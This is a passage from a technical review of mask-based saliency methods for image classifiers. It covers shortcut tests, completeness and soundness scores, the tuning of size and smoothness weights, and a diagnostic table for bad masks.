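| Random, scattered | 51.6% | 43.9% |

The masks keep most of their effect on the other classifier, so they don't depend entirely on artefacts specific to one network. But in these transfers they beat random pixels by only about 9 or 10 points. High transfer also isn't always desirable. If one classifier relies on a watermark and the other ignores it, a faithful mask for the first should do badly on the second.

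### Planted shortcuts

In most photographs, nobody knows which pixels the classifier uses. Even when every method marks the same region, as with the train tracks, the classifier may not rely on it. Planting a shortcut, as Schinagl and colleagues did with a white circle, provides a known answer, but they showed only example maps.

A more complete test would have four steps:

1. Add a small mark to every training photograph of one class and train a classifier on the result.
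2. Add the mark to new photographs of other classes, and remove it from photographs of the chosen class, to confirm that the classifier uses it.
3. Measure how often the mask includes the mark.
4. Repeat the test with a classifier trained on photographs in which the mark appears equally often in every class.

The last step catches methods that highlight anything conspicuous. A faithful mask should include the mark for the first classifier but not for the second.

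The second step matters because a classifier may learn both the mark and the object. If either alone is enough for it to predict "sunglasses", a sufficient mask can show only the glasses and still be faithful. Adding the mark to photographs of other objects avoids this problem, because the mark is then the only evidence for "sunglasses".

Passing such a test shows that a method can find a small, distinct mark. The method may still miss a shortcut spread across the image, such as a colour cast or the texture of snow, particularly if its loss favours small, compact masks.

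### Completeness and soundness

Most removal tests check only whether a mask can support the classifier's answer, which corresponds to what Gupta and colleagues call completeness. They also define soundness, which means that the same method should not be able to support a different answer. The names come from logic, where a good proof system can prove every true statement and no false ones.

Let $f$ be the classifier's probability for a label on the full image. Let $g$ be its average probability for that label as pixels return over grey, in the order given by the mask for that label. Apart from small thresholds that keep tiny probabilities from dominating, the scores are

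$$\text{completeness}=\min\!\left(\frac{g}{f},\,1\right),\qquad \text{soundness}=\min\!\left(\frac{f}{g},\,1\right)$$

Both equal 1 only when $g$ matches $f$. If a mask raised a label's probability from 0.47 to an average of 0.95, it would do very well on an insertion test, but its soundness would be only about 0.5.

For the earlier photograph with the labels "desk" and "desktop computer", the table gives the lower of the two labels' scores for each method:

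| Mask | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues, total variation weight 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Gupta and colleagues, total variation weight 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Phang and colleagues | 0.58 | 1.00 |

The stronger smoothing doubles soundness at almost no cost in completeness. Phang and colleagues' mask never overstates either label, but it understates both.

The same pattern appears across the ten-class subset, where Gupta and colleagues take each photograph's worst score over all labels and then average these scores. Their standard method learns a coarse mask and enlarges it fourfold, which also limits fine detail.

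| Method | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, total variation weight 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Weaker total variation, weight 0.001 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Full-resolution mask | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Phang and colleagues | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Spot at the centre | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Researchers had mainly justified total variation by saying that it removes artefacts and makes masks look natural. Gupta and colleagues object that what looks like an artefact to a person may affect the classifier's output. They instead justify smoothing on the grounds that it leaves the optimiser with fewer masks to choose from, which makes it harder to find one that supports a wrong label. Their theorem about unbroken runs of shuffled features, from the section on sharpness, also covers completeness, since it shows that some run of a suitable length supports the correct label with high probability.

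This is a good reason to smooth a mask, but smoothing improves soundness by restricting which masks the optimiser can produce. The classifier would still respond to the speckled patterns that smoothing rules out. Too much smoothing can also exclude thin or scattered evidence that the classifier uses, and a completeness test will detect this only if the remaining pixels fail to support the label.

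A method can also score well on soundness even if it explains only one label. Phang and colleagues' network outputs the same mask for every label, so it doesn't look for evidence for the wrong ones. When Gupta and colleagues used their own mask for the top label as the mask for every label, soundness rose sharply and completeness did not fall. Gupta and colleagues therefore also measure completeness on labels that the classifier did not choose but gave a probability of at least 0.01. Both single-mask methods do badly on this check.

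## Setting the weights together

The smoothness weight that worked best in Gupta and colleagues' tests might work badly with a different size weight. The terms of the loss trade off against each other, so changing one weight can change which mask has the lowest total loss.

### Why tuning one weight at a time fails

The invented photograph of a dog on a leash shows the problem when we measure each region's outline as well as its area. The table measures outlines by absolute total variation, divided by 100, for a 224 by 224 pixel image. It also includes a speckled mask of isolated pixels that happens to fool the classifier.

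| Region kept | Area | Outline | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 100% | 0 | 0.97 |
| Dog plus leash | 33% | 9 | 0.95 |
| Head plus leash | 11% | 7 | 0.90 |
| Head alone | 8% | 2.5 | 0.80 |
| Speckle | 2% | 40 | 0.75 |

The loss is $-\ln p + \lambda_a \times \text{area} + \lambda_s \times \text{outline}$. The next table shows which region has the lowest loss for each pair of weights.

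| | $\lambda_a = 1$ | $\lambda_a = 5$ | $\lambda_a = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda_s = 0$ | Head plus leash | Speckle | Speckle |
| $\lambda_s = 0.01$ | Head plus leash | Head alone | Speckle |
| $\lambda_s = 0.1$ | Head alone | Head alone | Head alone |
| $\lambda_s = 0.4$ | Whole image | Head alone | Head alone |

With a size weight of 1, raising the smoothness weight first shrinks the mask and then enlarges it. The leash drops out of the mask because its long, thin shape adds a lot of outline for its area. At the highest smoothness weight, the mask jumps from 8% of the image to all of it, because a full mask has no outline.

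Raising the size weight can bring speckle back. A smoothness weight of 0.01 prevents it at size weights of 1 and 5, but not at 20.

A researcher who set the size weight to 5 and then tuned only the smoothness weight would never find the leash. They would see speckle turn into a clean mask of the dog's head and might reasonably think they had finished.

### What published ablations show

An ablation removes or weakens one part of a method to measure what that part contributes. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, which trains the masking network and the classifier together, reports an ablation on CIFAR-100. Without the size term, the masks were almost uniformly white and the area under the insertion curve fell from 61% to 27%. But a uniform mask doesn't rank the pixels, so much of this drop probably comes from inserting them in an arbitrary order. Removing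 the smoothness term lowered the area only to 59%. The paper also says that smoothness improves accuracy, but accuracy on masked images was 67.3% without the term and 67.2% with it.

*EXP-CAM* varies the weights and shows the resulting masks without measuring them. With only the terms that match the classifier's activations and output, the mask kept nearly the whole image. Heavy area and total variation weights reduced it to a small part of the object. In another example, the mask covered a dog and its leash, which the paper interprets as a shortcut learned from the training data. Weaker penalties gave broader masks, and dropping the area term produced a segmentation-like mask of the full object.

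That last result is odd because, if the other terms stayed in place, a mask of all ones would make the activation, KL, total variation and binarisation terms exactly zero. Only the terms that raise the class probability could favour hiding anything, since hiding evidence against the class raises that probability further. The neat object shape may come from those terms, or from training that stopped before the mask filled the image. Either way, the shape isn't evidence that the classifier uses the whole object.

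*SSplain* measured the effect of its size limit and smoothness penalty on retinal images. Using both gave better results than leaving either out. The classifier's accuracy rose faster as the top-ranked pixels were restored and fell faster as they were removed, and the selected vessels formed longer connected pieces. All versions confined the mask to the vessels, so the result may not hold for photographs in which nobody has marked the relevant pixels.

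The same work tried limits of 75, 50, 25, 12.5 and 10% of the vessel pixels, and every measure got worse with limits below 50%. Insertion and deletion tests put small masks at a disadvantage, so they can favour looser limits even if the tightest mask is sufficient. The result therefore does not show that the classifier needs half the vessels.

### Settings that don't carry over

*SSplain* used a smoothness weight of $10^{-5}$ for retinal images, $10^{-3}$ for handwritten digits and $10^{-4}$ for pictures of clothing. Image size explains part of the difference. The retinal images are eight times as wide as the others, and enlarging a shape eightfold multiplies its total variation by eight, so they need a smaller weight. But the digit and clothing images are the same size, and their weights still differ by a factor of ten.

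The starting mask and the number of iterations also affect the result. The *Supplementary Material for “SSplain”* compares starting the mask from each pixel's brightness with starting it at 1 on every vessel. Starting at 1 gave larger, less smooth masks and did worse on every measure, even with 400 iterations instead of 50. If the starting mask still matters after 400 iterations, part of the final map may come from the image's brightness and not from the classifier.

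*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* controls size by pulling the mask values towards a target distribution, with most values near 0 or 1 and an average of about 0.29. This prevents the mask from meeting the target by dimming the whole image evenly, which an average-value penalty allows. In ultrasound scans, however, the mask could nearly meet the target by hiding only the black background, so it often kept the whole central part of the scan. Measuring size as a share of the non-black pixels, as *SSplain* does, would avoid this.

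Some settings do transfer to new kinds of images. Trędowicz and colleagues kept all their ImageNet settings when they applied SEAMS to colour photographs of infants' retinas. Its deletion score of 65.9 was the highest of six methods, although its lead over SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, was not statistically significant. SEAMS has no smoothness weight, so it had one fewer setting that might have needed changing.

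### The area sweep in *Extremal Contours*

Karimzadeh and colleagues, who describe each mask by a smooth outline, adjust the size weight automatically during optimisation:

$$\lambda_a = \min\left(5,\ \frac{1}{1-\cos(e_o,e_p)}\right)$$

Here $e_o$ and $e_p$ are the classifier's embeddings of the original and masked-in images, and $\cos$ is their cosine similarity. The automatic weight is 1 when the similarity is 0, 2 when it is 0.5, and stays at 5 from 0.8 upwards. The push to shrink the mask is therefore strongest once the mask already preserves the embedding well. The paper also says that the weight increases as the embeddings diverge, but the formula does the reverse.

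To test other mask sizes, they replaced this penalty with one on the difference between the mask's area and a target area, and repeated the optimisation for targets from 10% to 70% of the image. Larger masks preserved the classifier's output better, and removing the regions they covered damaged it more. Drawn together, the mask outlines for one photograph look like contour lines on a map.

Karimzadeh and colleagues regard this curve as a check that the masks are in meaningful places. Their plot also includes random circles of the same area, and the useful comparison is the gap between these and the learned masks. The upward trend alone can't show that the masks are well placed, because a randomly placed circle also keeps more evidence as it grows. A circle at the centre would be a harder baseline to beat, since ImageNet objects are often near the centre.

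They also varied the smoothness weight. High values gave nearly circular outlines and low values gave irregular ones, but in their example every mask ended up on the same object. Masks started from nine different positions also ended up there. This suggests that a mask's position can be fairly stable even when its outline depends on the settings.

### How the selection measure shapes the mask

The measure used to choose among the settings becomes part of the method. Phang and colleagues chose their settings by localisation error, so human-drawn boxes influenced their masks even though the loss never used the boxes.

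They trained five objectives with a frozen classifier, and which one performs best depends on the measure. One has the best localisation error and saliency metric, with masks that average 35.5% of the image. Another, with masks averaging 33.6%, has the best pixel average precision. A third, with masks averaging 57.8%, has the best pixel-level F1 score, but its 60.6 is barely better than the 59.8 for keeping the whole image.

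The range of weights searched also matters. For combined objectives, Phang and colleagues tried size weights from 1 to 15, and all four searches selected at least one weight at the end of that range. A wider search might have found better settings and produced masks of a different size.

Research on locating objects without training on boxes has the same problem. In *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024) point out that these methods still use human-drawn boxes to select models and set thresholds. Localisation got much worse when they selected models by class labels alone and set thresholds from each image. They propose replacing the human-drawn boxes with rough ones from general-purpose tools. This is sensible for finding objects, but it would keep the bias towards objects when the goal is to explain a classifier.

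Choosing weights separately for each image adds more freedom. *EXP-CAM* reports different weights for each of its ImageNet examples, five of which are shown in the table. "Preservation weight" is the combined weight of the two terms that raise the class probability, one over a black fill and one over noise.

| Image | Classifier | Area weight | Preservation weight | Ratio | Confidence, full image | Confidence, masked |
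|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House finch | EfficientNet | 15 | 10 | 1.5 | 0.11 | – |
| Zucchini | EfficientNet | 45 | 36 | 1.3 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Granny Smith apples | ConvNeXt | 24 | 12 | 2.0 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Jackfruit | MobileNet | 5.3 | 8.2 | 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Window shade | EfficientNet | 80 | 50 | 1.6 | 0.22 | 0.78 |

Relative to the preservation weight, the area weights differ by a factor of about three. Their raw values differ by a factor of 15, but this exaggerates the difference, because multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the best mask unchanged. A factor of three is enough to make the mask sizes incomparable, and the classifiers differ as well, so a larger mask for the jackfruit than for the apples wouldn't show that a classifier needs more evidence for jackfruit.

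The paper doesn't explain how these weights were chosen. If a person adjusts them until the mask looks right, the mask will tend to match that person's idea of the object, and the match will be weak evidence about the classifier.

### A procedure for choosing settings

A fairer approach is to treat size as something to vary and report:

1. Fix the target, the fill and the design of the masking network first. Changing any of them can change the mask even if the weights stay the same, as happened when Phang and colleagues varied the classifier layers that their masking network could read.
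2. Choose two or three smoothness weights. For each one, sweep the size weight from a value that gives a nearly full mask to one that gives a nearly empty mask, multiplying it by three or four each time.
3. Run the classifier on held-out images, using a fill that training did not use. Plot the average mask size against the class probability that remains. Mark the probability for the full image, and add a central disc of each size for comparison.
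4. Pick two or three points before the curve drops sharply, and run the dependence tests from the previous section on them.
5. Report the whole curve, and show several masks for each example image. Choose the example images before looking at their masks, and use new images for the final scores.

The numbers below are invented. The classifier's average probability on the full images is 0.88.

| Smoothness | Size weight | Average mask | Probability, training fill | Probability, new fill | Central disc, new fill |
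|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 35% | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Low | 2 | 12% | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| Low | 8 | 3% | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| High | 0.5 | 40% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| High | 2 | 15% | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| High | 8 | 7% | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.14 |

Masks learned with low smoothness and a size weight of 8 probably depend on an adversarial pattern. With the training fill, they keep 3% of the image and preserve almost all of the probability, but with the new fill the probability falls to 0.24. A researcher who tested only with the training fill would have chosen this setting as the best.

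The two settings with a size weight of 2 are hard to choose between. One keeps 12% of the image at a probability of 0.83, and the other keeps 15% at 0.82. Both should go on to the dependence tests, and both masks should be shown, because thin evidence such as the leash might appear only with low smoothness. Smoothness also changes the mask size, so comparing rows with the same size weight can be misleading. It is better to compare the two curves at the same mask size.

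The goal is to match the full image's probability, so values above 0.88 aren't better. Confidence rose in every *EXP-CAM* example in the table for which the paper reported it, probably because the masks hid evidence against the class.

Averages can also hide unstable masks. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) found in *SAM* that many explanation methods are highly sensitive to their settings, and that even a new random seed can change the explanation. The average accuracy scores that researchers usually report did not reflect this sensitivity. Two settings can therefore fall at the same point on the curve but mark different pixels in most images. Showing several masks per image, or measuring how much the masks from neighbouring settings overlap, reveals these differences.

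Shorter runs can narrow down the settings in a sweep. Trędowicz and colleagues needed 49.4 seconds per image for 500 steps and 4.9 seconds for 50, so testing twelve settings would take about ten minutes per image with the longer runs and about one minute with the shorter ones. For masking networks, Phang and colleagues' good results with ten photographs per class suggest that a small training set is enough for a first sweep. The chosen settings still need a full-length run, because longer optimisation can shrink the mask even with the same weights.

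### Diagnosing a bad mask

Several of these problems look alike. A full mask, for example, can come from too weak a size penalty or too much smoothing. The checks below help separate the causes.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Full mask | The size weight is too low, or the smoothness weight is so high that any outline raises the loss too much | Lower the smoothness weight alone. If the mask shrinks, smoothing was the cause |
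| Empty mask | The size weight is too high, or the fill itself provides evidence for the class | Run the classifier on the fill alone, then cut the size weight tenfold |
| Even grey mask | The optimiser has dimmed the whole image to lower the average mask value | Round the mask to 0 or 1 and see whether the class probability survives |
| Speckle | The smoothness weight is too low for this size weight, and the mask may be adversarial | Change the fill, or shift the mask by a few pixels. An adversarial mask should stop working |
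| The same object for every class | The masking network ignores the class, or never receives it | Request masks for two classes on a photograph that contains both |
| A neat outline that ignores the classifier | The masking network has learned what objects look like, or someone chose the settings by overlap with objects | Train a new masking network for a classifier with random weights and see whether the outline remains |
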